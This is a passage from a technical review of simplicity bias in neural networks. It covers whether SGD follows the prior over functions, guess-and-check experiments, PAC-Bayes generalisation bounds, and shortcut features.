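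ReLU networks were also less suited to tables of measurements, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly. On 16 real datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, which combine many simple yes-or-no splits. Networks with designed activation functions closed the gap, and those with a separate function for each column did better still. However, the best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU networks did quite well on some.

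A preference for simple functions can also make a network rely on the wrong feature. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network used only the digit, and it did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Changing the activation function could make a network rely more on the photograph, but with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digit.

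These experiments used small fully connected networks, and most of them used real-valued inputs, unlike the seven-bit experiments. An activation function designed for one dataset has an advantage over a ReLU that complexity does not fully explain. On one collection of house-number images, networks with equally complex functions differed in accuracy depending on their activation function. The results show that ReLUs are not always the best choice, but not that simplicity bias accounts for the whole difference.

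### Quantum networks and the encoding of inputs

How a network receives its inputs can also determine its bias. The clearest example is quantum neural networks, which are quantum circuits with adjustable settings. One part of the circuit encodes the input as a quantum state, another transforms that state according to the settings, and a measurement gives the output. In *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, Pointing (2024) drew 100,000 random settings for circuits with five-bit inputs and counted the resulting functions, using several encodings.

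Basis encoding gives each string its own state, at right angles to all the others. The circuit's transformations preserve these angles, so it cannot treat some strings as more alike than others. Pointing proves that a circuit with this encoding has no bias if it can compute every Boolean function. After fitting 16 of the 32 strings, such a circuit predicted the other 16 no better than chance.

Amplitude encoding uses the bits as the coordinates of a single vector, so strings with many 1s in common get similar states. This produced a bias towards low LZ complexity, but it also meant that the circuit cannot compute some functions, including parity on three bits and at least 5,612 of the 65,536 functions on four bits.

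Two other encodings favoured truth tables with mostly 0s or mostly 1s and did badly on simple balanced functions, such as one whose outputs alternate between 0 and 1. One of these encodings, the ZZ feature map, also strongly favoured parity and generalised well on it, even though parity has high LZ complexity.

Pointing suggests that quantum networks face a trade-off between a useful bias and the ability to express every function. A few encodings tested on very short strings are limited evidence for a general rule, and ordinary ReLU networks can have both properties. The experiments still show that adjustable parameters are not enough to produce a simplicity bias. They used only finite inputs, and the unbiased case cannot extend to a continuum of inputs, because a circuit with finitely many qubits has only finitely many mutually orthogonal states.

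## Whether training follows the prior

The second step in the explanation is that SGD finds each function f that fits the training set with probability of about P(f)/P(U), the probability that random weights produce f given that they fit the training set. If it does, the bias of random weights carries over to trained networks. But SGD moves step by step from a single random setting of the weights, so it could easily favour functions that take up little of the weight space.

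### A case where the match is exact

The two methods agree exactly if gradient descent trains only the last layer of an infinitely wide network, starting from Gaussian weights, until the outputs equal numerical targets. The output is then a weighted sum of fixed features, the signals from the last hidden layer.

A linear model with two weights shows why gradient descent can give the same distribution of outputs as drawing weights from the prior and keeping those that fit the data. Suppose we draw w₁ and w₂ independently from a standard Gaussian, and the only training example has the features (1, 1) and the target 2, so the weights fit when w₁ + w₂ = 2. Each gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference keeps its random starting value. If we instead draw pairs at random and keep those that add up to 2, the difference has the same distribution, because the sum and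 difference of two such Gaussians are independent. On a new input with the features (1, 0), both methods give outputs with mean 1 and variance 1/2.

The argument extends to any number of weights and examples. Training changes only the combinations of weights that affect the training outputs. But ordinary training changes every layer of a finite network and often stops as soon as the classifications are right, so experiments are needed to measure how closely it still follows the prior.

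### The seven-bit test

In an early comparison, Valle Pérez and colleagues fixed one target function with an LZ score of 84 and trained their seven-bit network on 118 of the 128 strings. Each training set left ten strings unseen, so 1,024 (2^10) functions fitted it. They averaged the probability of finding each function over many training sets.

Plain SGD again failed to fit all the training examples, so they used Adam and their variant that favours recently misclassified examples. They used the Gaussian process approximation for the random draws.

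The agreement was close, with some scatter, when the Gaussian process assumed a standard deviation of 10 for the weights and bias terms. With a standard deviation of 1, the correlation was significantly worse. Valle Pérez and colleagues preferred large values because they wanted to approximate uniform sampling from all the weights that fit. But the default starting weights they describe for their other fully connected networks correspond to a value of about 1. If the small network started from similar weights, its actual prior was the one that matched less well. Their calculation also replaced the sharp threshold at the output with a gradual one. This approximation distorts the result more when the outputs are small, so it could partly explain the poorer match.

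Averaging over training sets also makes any two learners look more alike. The target function fits every training set. A function that differs from it on one string fits only the sets that leave out that string, about 7.8% of them, and a function that differs on two strings fits about 0.55%. Two learners' averages would therefore be correlated even if the learners had nothing in common except fitting their training data.

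Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that the weights of networks trained with SGD had about a tenth of the variance assumed in the Gaussian process calculations. Using the measured variance made the error bounds much worse. They took this as a possible sign that SGD has a stronger or better bias than the prior alone, perhaps because it is more likely to reach flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error.

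### The test on images and text

In 2020, Mingard and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on four datasets, each reduced to two classes.

| Data | Task | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | even or odd digit | 10,000 | 100 |
| Fashion-MNIST | two groups of clothing | 10,000 | 100 |
| IMDb film reviews | positive or negative | 45,000 | 50 |
| Ionosphere measurements | two classes, from 34 measurements | 301 | 50 |

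They used fully connected networks, convolutional networks and, for the reviews, an LSTM, which reads text in sequence. They trained with plain SGD and its variants Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop. In each experiment they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks from fresh random weights, stopped each one when it first fitted all the training examples, and counted how often each labelling of the test examples came up. They again used the Gaussian process in place of random draws.

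In the main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible labellings of the 100 test images, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process. The probabilities that the two methods gave these labellings typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 labellings that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the Gaussian process's. SGD misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Gaussian process 1.61%.

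The other networks, datasets and optimisers gave similar results, though the match was often looser. This may be partly because cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification, required an approximation. Increasing the MNIST training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images made the match much closer.

Mingard and colleagues explain the match between training and the prior by the sizes of regions in weight space. If one function takes up a vastly larger region than another, training probably also reaches it from many more starting points, even if the number of starting points isn't exactly proportional to the size of the region. This argument depends on the regions differing enormously in size, because the details of the optimiser can outweigh small differences.

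Batch size and learning rate have measurable effects on error. With Adam on MNIST, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and then quadrupling the learning rate reduced it to 2.14%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects, because a network that ignored the structure of the images would be wrong about half the time.

### How much the agreement proves

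A commenter on the forum post *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* criticised the experiments, pointing out that many of the plots showed large deviations from equality and gave no statistical measure of fit. In the commenter's view, the experiments established that the architecture contributes a bias but did not rule out that SGD contributes one too. Ruling this out would require showing that little bias remains after subtracting the prior's contribution.

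After hearing from one of the researchers and reading the full paper, the same commenter made an order-of-magnitude estimate and changed position. The commenter now accepted that the prior accounts for the vast majority of the bias, but said the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small contribution from SGD.

Based on the published numbers, the average labelling has an estimated probability of about 10^−30. The few tens of leading labellings have probabilities of a few per cent each, about 28 orders of magnitude higher. Probabilities estimated from random draws match SGD's to within about one order of magnitude.

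However, most of those 28 orders of magnitude follow from accuracy alone. Any learner that gets each test image wrong independently with probability 2%, even one unrelated to neural networks, labels all 100 images correctly 13% of the time, which is about 10^29 times the average probability. The estimate therefore shows that the prior is enough to produce accuracy like SGD's, but not that SGD gets its accuracy from the prior.

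A better test is whether the two methods make the same mistakes. Mingard and colleagues found that, under both methods, errors on different test images were roughly independent. The probabilities of all 913 shared labellings can therefore be approximated from 100 numbers, the error rates on the individual images. Much of the agreement arises because both methods misclassify the same few digits at similar rates.

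Even so, a method can be accurate without matching SGD this well. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks trained in tiny steps. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of the other two methods, but SGD produced one of the kernel's labellings only 65.8% of the time. Random draws from the prior predicted SGD's labellings better than this idealised theory of gradient descent did.

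The match largely broke down when they randomised 20% of the MNIST training labels. The labellings found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's, so most training runs ended at labellings that the random draws did not produce. Training also generalised worse, with an average error of 13.4% against 5.8%. Wrong labels make the target more complex and weaken the prior's preference among the functions that fit, so the regions of weight space that produce those functions differ less in size.

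In theory, random draws could plausibly do well on noisy labels, but the available guarantee is weak. *Deep lifts* bounds the error at roughly the network's width times the share of corrupted labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network 1,024 units wide, this bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

### Random search in place of gradient descent

If SGD is not the main source of the bias, other ways of finding weights that fit the training data should generalise about as well. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) describes training one image classifier with 11 methods that use gradients and two that do not. With every method, the classifier generalised far better than a linear model. A special property of plain SGD therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but all 13 methods still search for a good fit by improving on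 earlier attempts.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) went further and included guess-and-check, which draws complete sets of weights at random until one classifies every training example correctly. On small training sets, its accuracy on new examples was comparable to SGD's. Chiang and colleagues concluded that generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser. This idea is now known as the volume hypothesis: among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that generalise badly.

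Guess-and-check works on finite networks and needs no Gaussian process, but the number of guesses it needs grows exponentially with the number of examples. Uniform guessing fits 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 tries on average, which a computer can manage. For 10,000 MNIST images, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a Gaussian process to estimate the chance that a random network fits the labels at around 10^−620.

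Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a flaw in it. They trained 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell 0s from 7s using 16 MNIST images. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With a standard starting distribution, which gives smaller weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

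The scale of the weights does not affect this network's classifications, so guess-and-check gives the same results at any scale. The scale does affect SGD. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies the training images correctly, its loss is already tiny and the gradients almost vanish. Training then effectively stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the training images.

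Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted every training image, but further training improved their accuracy on new images in almost all cases. SGD must therefore reach functions that are uncommon among those that fit, which contradicts the second link for these small training sets.

How much of SGD's accuracy the prior explains depends on the measure. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, random draws gave 82.8% and SGD gave 96.3%, so the prior accounts for about 70% of the gain over guessing. But SGD made nearly four-fifths fewer errors than random draws.

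Peleg and Hein object that Mingard and colleagues' approximation requires infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. The two experiments also used very different amounts of data, 16 training images in one and 10,000 in the other. Pakman and colleagues name training set size as one reason why tests of the volume hypothesis disagree, and the match Mingard and colleagues found became closer as they added data. SGD's advantage over random draws may likewise shrink with more data, but nobody can test this by guess-and-check with thousands of images.

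Theory gives some support to the idea that random draws do well with enough data. *Deep lifts* applies its theorem to functions that are averages of possibly infinitely many ReLU units, with a limit on their overall size. With p inputs, n examples and a network of width W, the squared error of randomly drawn fitting weights shrinks at least as fast as

(W/n)^((p+3)/(2p+3)),

up to logarithmic factors. For ten inputs the power is about 0.57, so ten times as many examples reduce this limit by a factor of about 3.7. For a fixed width, that equals the best rate known for any method on noiseless data of this kind. A clever optimiser is therefore not necessary for a good rate, at least for these functions, though the constants in the bound are far too large to predict the accuracy of an actual network.

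### Width and depth

Changing the size of the network is another way to separate the effect of SGD from that of the architecture. If a change in size affects networks trained by SGD and randomly drawn networks alike, it probably works through the prior. Peleg and Hein made this comparison for a fully connected network, LeNet and a small residual network, using pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR10 and training sets of at most 32 images.

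Making the networks wider clearly improved SGD's accuracy but left the accuracy of randomly drawn networks almost unchanged. The probability that random weights fit the training set didn't change with width either. We would expect this if the prior stops changing once a network is wide enough. The benefit of width must then come from training, and Peleg and Hein found that wider networks trained with SGD left more room between the training images and the class boundary.

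The narrow networks could have generalised better. When Peleg and Hein trained the narrowest one on 400 images, it fit all of them and generalised well, so its weights had good settings. SGD did not find those settings when the training set was small.

Chiang and colleagues compared networks with the same normalised loss and concluded that width also makes randomly drawn networks more accurate. Some normalisation is necessary, because scaling up the weights of a network that classifies every example correctly lowers its loss without changing its predictions. They divided the output by the product of the sizes of the layers' weights, which behaves differently in wide and narrow networks. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output at any training or test image, and found that wider random networks were less accurate at a fixed normalised loss. Peleg and Hein therefore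 based their conclusions on average accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

Depth had the opposite effect to width. Extra layers made random draws less accurate in every setting and made SGD either less accurate or no better. Random weights in deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training set. Since both methods behaved similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, because deeper networks often do better with plenty of data.

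These trends don't hold for every model. In matrix factorisation, a simple model that theorists often study in place of a full network, guess-and-check provably generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

### What training adds

Training itself may favour low-degree functions. In 2022 Abbe and colleagues proposed that gradient descent does so when part of a Boolean domain is missing from the training data. The three-bit network from the spectral analysis shows how this can happen. Suppose the target is x₁ and the training set contains only the four strings with x₃ = 1. On these strings x₁ and x₁x₃ are identical, so both fit the examples equally well, but they give opposite answers on the other four.

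The eigenvalues for degrees 1 and 2 are 1/6 and 1/18, a 3:1 ratio. Kernel regression divides the target between the two patterns in that ratio and learns ¾x₁ + ¼x₁x₃. Where x₃ = −1 this equals ½x₁, which has the same sign as the lower-degree rule, x₁. Among random networks that exactly fit the four training outputs, about 71% agree with x₁ on a given unseen string. The same is true of networks in which gradient descent trains only the last layer. In this case the preference for low degree is already in the prior, and training preserves it.

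Feature learning is a stronger candidate, because a network with a fixed kernel cannot do it and can only change how it combines existing features. Mingard, Rees and colleagues describe feature learning as a change, during training, in the correlations between a layer's outputs at different inputs. This changes which inputs the network treats as similar.

A network with two inputs shows what difference this can make. It computes a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, and its only training example has the inputs (1, 2) and the target 2. If we fix a₁ and a₂ at the same value and train b₁ and b₂ from zero, the products a₁b₁ and a₂b₂ end at 0.4 and 0.8. If we instead train all four weights from 0.01, the products end at about 0.01 and 1.00. The product a₂b₂ grows faster at first because x₂ is the larger input, and the gap widens because each weight grows at a rate proportional to the weight it is multiplied by. The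 trained network's output barely depends on x₁, which helps if the true rule depends only on x₂ and does harm if it depends on both.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues accept that feature learning matters in practice. They cite work that links it to simpler functions and better generalisation. Feature learning also lets a network reuse on one task what it learned on another. But they think it is unlikely to explain why networks generalise at all, because kernel methods with fixed features can also fit almost any labels and still generalise well, often nearly as well as trained networks. On even and odd MNIST digits, the Gaussian process was slightly more accurate than the network trained with SGD.

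This argument is convincing for tasks that fixed kernels can learn, of which MNIST is one of the easiest. It does not cover targets such as the product of four particular bits out of 128. A fixed kernel fails to learn most of these products even with a million examples.

Feature learning does not require SGD, however. Mingard, Rees and colleagues note that finite networks can learn features and infinitely wide ones do not. This includes finite networks found by guess-and-check, which samples weights at random and keeps them only if they fit the training data. Such a network can also have hidden units that respond to the right four bits. A gap between SGD and a Gaussian process could therefore come from the optimiser or from the network's finite width. Comparing SGD with guess-and-check avoids this ambiguity because both use the same finite network, but the comparison is feasible only for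 training sets of a few dozen examples.

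## From a simple prior to good generalisation

Even if a network's prior favours simple functions and training largely preserves this bias, that doesn't show that the network will predict well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the missing step an explanatory gap. They say researchers find that training favours some of the functions that fit the data, interpret this as a bias towards simplicity, and then assume that such a bias is good for generalisation. Theorems supported the older appeal to simplicity in learning theory, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of none that supports this one.

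### Small classes and simple functions

The older theorems apply to learners that choose from a limited class of functions. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits m independent random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. If the class contains N functions, the probability that any function this bad fits all the examples is at most N(1 − ε)^m. Setting that probability equal to a small number δ gives a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class that fits the examples satisfies

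−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln N + ln(1/δ)]/m.

For a million functions, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 1.7%.

The guarantee depends only on N, the number of functions. A million patternless tables, fixed in advance, get the same guarantee as a million short formulas. For infinite classes, theorists replace N with the capacity of the class, which measures how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. A class can have a short description and still have unlimited capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter α but can fit any labels on suitably chosen points.

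The theorems about classes also don't assume that the target is simple. If no function in a small class matches the target, the training error will usually be high, so the user can tell that the class is a poor fit. An explanation based on a preference for simple functions needs the assumption that simple functions are more often right.

Experiments link the simplicity of individual networks to generalisation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measured simplicity on continuous inputs by gradually blending one image into another and recording how the network's output changed. They fitted a polynomial to this curve and added up the degrees of its terms, each weighted by the absolute value of its coefficient. The network's effective degree is the average of this sum over many pairs of images.

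Across 27 combinations of training settings for the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. Sharpness, a popular measure of how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, correlated less strongly with the gap. Adding a penalty on high degrees during training also improved generalisation on several image and text tasks, which is better evidence than a correlation. These results show that simplicity by this measure helps on those tasks, but they don't prove that it must.

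### Replacing the number of functions with a prior

One can adapt the older argument to a learner that can express every function. The derivation above allows each of the N functions an equal share, δ/N, of the total risk of failure. If we instead allow each function f the share δP(f), the risks still add up to δ, and the guarantee becomes

−ln(1 − error of f) ≤ [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)]/m.

As Mingard and colleagues point out, this bound reduces to the one for a class of N functions when the prior is uniform. An uneven prior can give a much tighter bound. Suppose we draw 100 examples at random from the 128 seven-bit strings, allowing repeats, and all of them have the label 0. Under a uniform prior over all 2^128 functions, the bound on the error of the constant-0 function is 60%, which is useless. The threshold unit without a bias term gives that function a prior probability of 1/128, which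 lowers the bound to 7.5%.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a related bound in which the prior falls as 2^−K, where K is the length of a function's description in a code where no description is the beginning of another. With n examples, the error exceeds the training error by at most

√[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)].

For a description of 1,000 bits and δ = 0.05, that is about 19 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 1.9 with a million.

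This bound gives a good guarantee only to a small class of functions, and the guarantee comes from their small number. The probabilities in a prior cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 2^k functions can have a prior of 2^−k or more. The bound still resembles the theorem that Sterkenburg and colleagues could not find, because it applies to individual functions, uses their description length, and requires no assumption about the target. But any other prior fixed before seeing the data would give the same kind of guarantee for the functions it favours. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about bounds of this type, which are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. Whether such functions exist depends on the learning problem.

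### A bound that uses only the training labels

The bound for individual functions fails on a sphere or a Gaussian, where P(f) is usually zero and ln(1/P(f)) is infinite. PAC-Bayes theory avoids this by bounding the average error of a random draw from all the functions that fit. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Valle Pérez and colleagues used the version

−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)]/(m − 1),

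where P(U) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that random weights give all m training examples the right label. This can be positive even if every exact function has probability zero.

For example, suppose a threshold unit on a circle labels 1,000 random points, and we want to learn its rule. The directions that fit all 1,000 labels typically make up about a thousandth of the circle. With P(U) = 1/1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error is 1.7%. The true average error is below 0.1%, so the bound is loose but useful, and we can compute it without counting how often any function recurs.

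For their two-class image data, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(U) with the Gaussian process approximation and compared the bound with the error of networks trained on 10,000 images. The last column of the table converts each bound into −log₂ P(U), the number of bits needed to encode the 10,000 labels using the prior. The conversion assumes δ = 0.05, but the exact value hardly matters because the whole term ln(2m/δ) adds only about 19 bits.

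| Network and data | True error | Bound | Bits for 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 2,050 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 2,750 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 9,550 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 3.1% | 16.9% | 2,650 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 7.0% | 18.8% | 3,000 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR10 | 34.1% | 51.8% | 10,500 |

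Encoding the labels by uniform guessing takes 10,000 bits. The convolutional prior reduces this by about four-fifths for MNIST but by less than 5% for CIFAR10, where the resulting bound is barely better than chance. For the fully connected network, the estimated prior gives the true CIFAR10 labels a lower probability than uniform guessing does, yet the trained network classifies 66% of new images correctly.

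These two facts are compatible because the number of bits depends on confidence as well as accuracy. We can encode the labels one at a time, using the probability that the earlier labels imply for each. A label given 99% probability takes 0.014 bits, but one given 1% takes 6.6 bits. A predictor that is always 99% confident and right 66% of the time needs about 2.3 bits per label, more than the one bit needed for a coin flip. The estimates of P(U) are also approximate, so the excess over 10,000 bits may not be real.

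The bound is also loose because P(U) depends on how hard every label is to predict, including the first ones, which are harder than the last because the learner has seen less data. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, worked out the effect for learners whose error falls in proportion to m^−α, with α between 0 and 1. For large training sets, the bound then falls at the same rate as the true error. If mistakes are spread evenly enough over the inputs, the ratio of the bound to the error approaches 1/(1 − α), which is 2 for α = 1/2. If they are concentrated on a few difficult inputs, the ratio is larger. In the table, the ratio is about 1.5 for CIFAR10 and nearly 6 for MNIST with the convolutional network.

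Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets. It tracked the differences between datasets and training set sizes, and many of the differences between architectures, but couldn't account for the effects of network width or the choice of optimiser. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) cautions that although a higher marginal likelihood gives a stronger guarantee, the best current PAC-Bayes bounds for deep learning have only a limited connection to the marginal likelihood and to generalisation.

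The bound applies to random draws from the functions that fit the training data, so using it for SGD requires an assumption about training. Valle-Pérez and Louis weakened that assumption by proving a version that holds for all but a share γ of the draws. This adds ln(1/γ) to the numerator, but even with γ = 10^−100, the MNIST bound rises only from 13.4% to about 15.4%. SGD could make some functions 10^90 times more likely than random draws do, and its error would still exceed this limit in fewer than one run in ten billion. With enough data, the guarantee therefore doesn't require SGD to follow the prior closely.

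The bound is not useful for small training sets. Peleg and Hein's main comparison of SGD with guess-and-check uses 16 examples, for which the bound would be 35% even if every random network fitted the labels.

### The prior has to match the target

Nothing in the PAC-Bayes bound refers to simplicity. The threshold unit with seven inputs computes constant 0 with probability 1/128. We can generate a patternless table of 128 bits by flipping coins, then reverse the unit's output on every string where the table has a 1. The altered learner computes the patternless table with probability 1/128, so it has the same guarantee on that table as the original unit has on constant 0, and learns it just as easily.

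Linking simplicity to generalisation requires separate evidence about which functions have a high prior. To guarantee generalisation on simple targets, that evidence must show that their prior is not too low. The bound from algorithmic information theory can't show this, because it sets no lower limit on the prior. Some simple rules, such as copying in a fully connected network, have tiny priors, and the PAC-Bayes bound would be weak for them.

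*Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Berchenko, 2024) gives an example where a lower limit exists. The learner draws a large random formula in the shape of a tree, and redraws the whole tree until it fits all the training examples. Each internal node is AND or OR with equal probability, and each leaf is a random input bit or its negation.

Berchenko argues that a uniform choice among all Boolean functions is a misleading baseline, because people build functions from parts, and combining parts at random favours simple functions.

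Let L be the number of AND and OR gates in the smallest tree that computes the target, n the number of input bits and s the number of examples. The proof has three steps:

1. By an earlier theorem about random trees, a single draw computes the target with probability at least ¼(8n)^−L. The learner therefore needs at most about 4(8n)^L draws on average.
2. A function that agrees with the target on at most a share a of all inputs fits the s examples with probability at most a^s.
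3. The probability of ever accepting such a poor function is therefore at most roughly 4(8n)^L × a^s. This is tiny if L ln(8n) is well below s ln(1/a).

Berchenko applies the result to black-and-white images of 784 pixels. With a million examples, the learner should beat chance if the target needs at most roughly 350,000 gates. That figure uses a base-ten logarithm where the proof needs a natural one, and it omits the constant 8. With both corrected, the limit is about 79,000 gates for beating chance and about 12,000 for agreeing with the target on 90% of inputs. These limits are still generous, since a tree with thousands of gates can express very complicated rules.

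The theorem links the simplicity of a single function to good generalisation only when the target is simple in the learner's own language. The parity of 16 bits needs 255 gates in such a tree. About 12,000 random examples out of the 65,536 strings would be enough for 90% agreement, although the learner might need around 10^538 draws to find a tree that fits. But parity is among the hardest functions to learn for kernel regression with a wide fully connected network.

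### Are real targets simple?

A learner must assume something about its targets to generalise. David Wolpert proved in his 1996 no-free-lunch theorem that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen inputs if all yes-or-no labellings are equally likely. Simon and colleagues derived a more detailed version for kernel regression, in which raising the eigenvalue of one pattern while leaving the others fixed can only help the network learn that pattern and can only make it worse at learning the rest.

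Goldblum and colleagues relate the theorem to compression. A classifier that predicts labels better than chance can be used to encode them in fewer bits. Random labels are almost always incompressible, so describing the classifier must take about as many bits as it saves. To shorten a million random yes-or-no labels by 10%, for example, a classifier needs a description of roughly 100,000 bits. An average over all labellings is therefore an average over labels that almost all contain nothing to learn.

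Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and several tables of measurements. They counted the bits for the trained network, the decoding program and the remaining errors. On most of the datasets, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly.

The MNIST figures above lead to the same conclusion without any training. At most 2^2,050 labellings can have a prior of 2^−2,050 or more, so fewer than one labelling in 10^2,390 is as probable under the convolutional prior as the true one. For CIFAR10, the proportion is about one in 10^134, so even its true labelling is far from typical.

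Different kinds of data also seem to share some structure. Goldblum and colleagues converted tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into images and trained convolutional networks on them. These networks suit images because neighbouring pixels are related, but neighbouring columns in the tables have no special relation. The resulting generalisation guarantees still accounted for most of the networks' accuracy. In another experiment, both GPT-3 and untrained language models of the same type assigned higher probability to number sequences that a short formula could generate. A shared bias is not necessarily the best one for every task, though, since ordinary ReLU networks often do worse than decision trees on tables.

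We still need to explain why real labels match the prior. One possible answer is that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the success of machine learning may be evidence for this claim, but then the claim cannot explain that success. The estimates of P(U) partly avoid this circularity because they use only training labels and untrained networks, not performance on new data. They show that the labels in these datasets match the prior, but not why.

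Sterkenburg and colleagues also suggest that people help create the match by choosing, standardising and labelling data in ways that make patterns easy to find. This is plausible for CIFAR10, whose creators sorted small pictures into ten distinct classes, but less so for internet text, which people select much less carefully.

A more modest approach is to look for the relevant structure in one domain at a time. The philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that natural images have statistical regularities, including power laws, which deep networks are well suited to exploit. If they are right, the explanation of why networks generalise on images depends on those regularities, and it is unclear whether "simplicity" is a good name for them.

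### When the simple rule is the wrong one

The guarantees above assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data, so a network can satisfy them and still fail on data from another source. In a well-known example, a classifier has to separate water birds from land birds, and most of the water birds in the training pictures appear against water. The classifier can then rely on the background, a shortcut feature that is easy to learn and usually right but misleading for a duck on a lawn. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes simplicity bias as a cause of such failures, because the patterns that are easiest to learn may not hold in a new setting.

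Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that the amount of training data determines which feature a network uses. They treat learning as choosing the shortest two-part description of the training labels, with a fixed number of bits for the rule and further bits per example to correct its predictions. With few examples, a crude but short rule is cheapest. A longer and more accurate rule takes over once the number of examples reaches

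N = (additional bits for the longer rule)/(bits it saves per example).

One test of this used coloured pictures of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell whether the digit was at least 5. In one setting, the digit's shape always gave the right label, while its colour (red or green) gave the right label 75% of the time. Correcting the errors of the colour rule takes about 0.81 bits per label. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, it would give the shorter total description after about 1,230 examples. The trained networks did rely on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many.

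In another setting, more data had the opposite effect. Marty and colleagues made 15% of the labels disagree with the shape and added a column of black and white pixels at the edge of each picture. The pictures came from two groups with opposite colour codes, and each group had its own set of 50 patterns of these pixels. A network that memorised which patterns belonged to which group could work out the colour code and predict even the labels that disagreed with the shape, but this rule fails on pictures with new patterns. It saves about 0.61 bits per label compared with the rule based on shape, so if it took 5,000 more bits to describe, it would give a shorter total description beyond about 8,200 examples. The networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data, then switched to the pixel patterns, so the preference for simple rules helped them generalise until they had enough data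 to favour the memorised rule.

Marty and colleagues repeated the experiment with different amounts of noise and different numbers of patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. But the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch because each of its candidate rules uses only one type of feature. The networks were all small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating description lengths required training many networks from scratch.

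They estimated those lengths by training networks on growing datasets in which only one feature was informative, and adding up the excess prediction error along the way. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network needs few examples to learn it. The agreement therefore shows that we can predict which of several features a network will use from how quickly it learns each one separately. It doesn't show that the features it learns quickly are simple by a measure independent of the network, such as LZ complexity.
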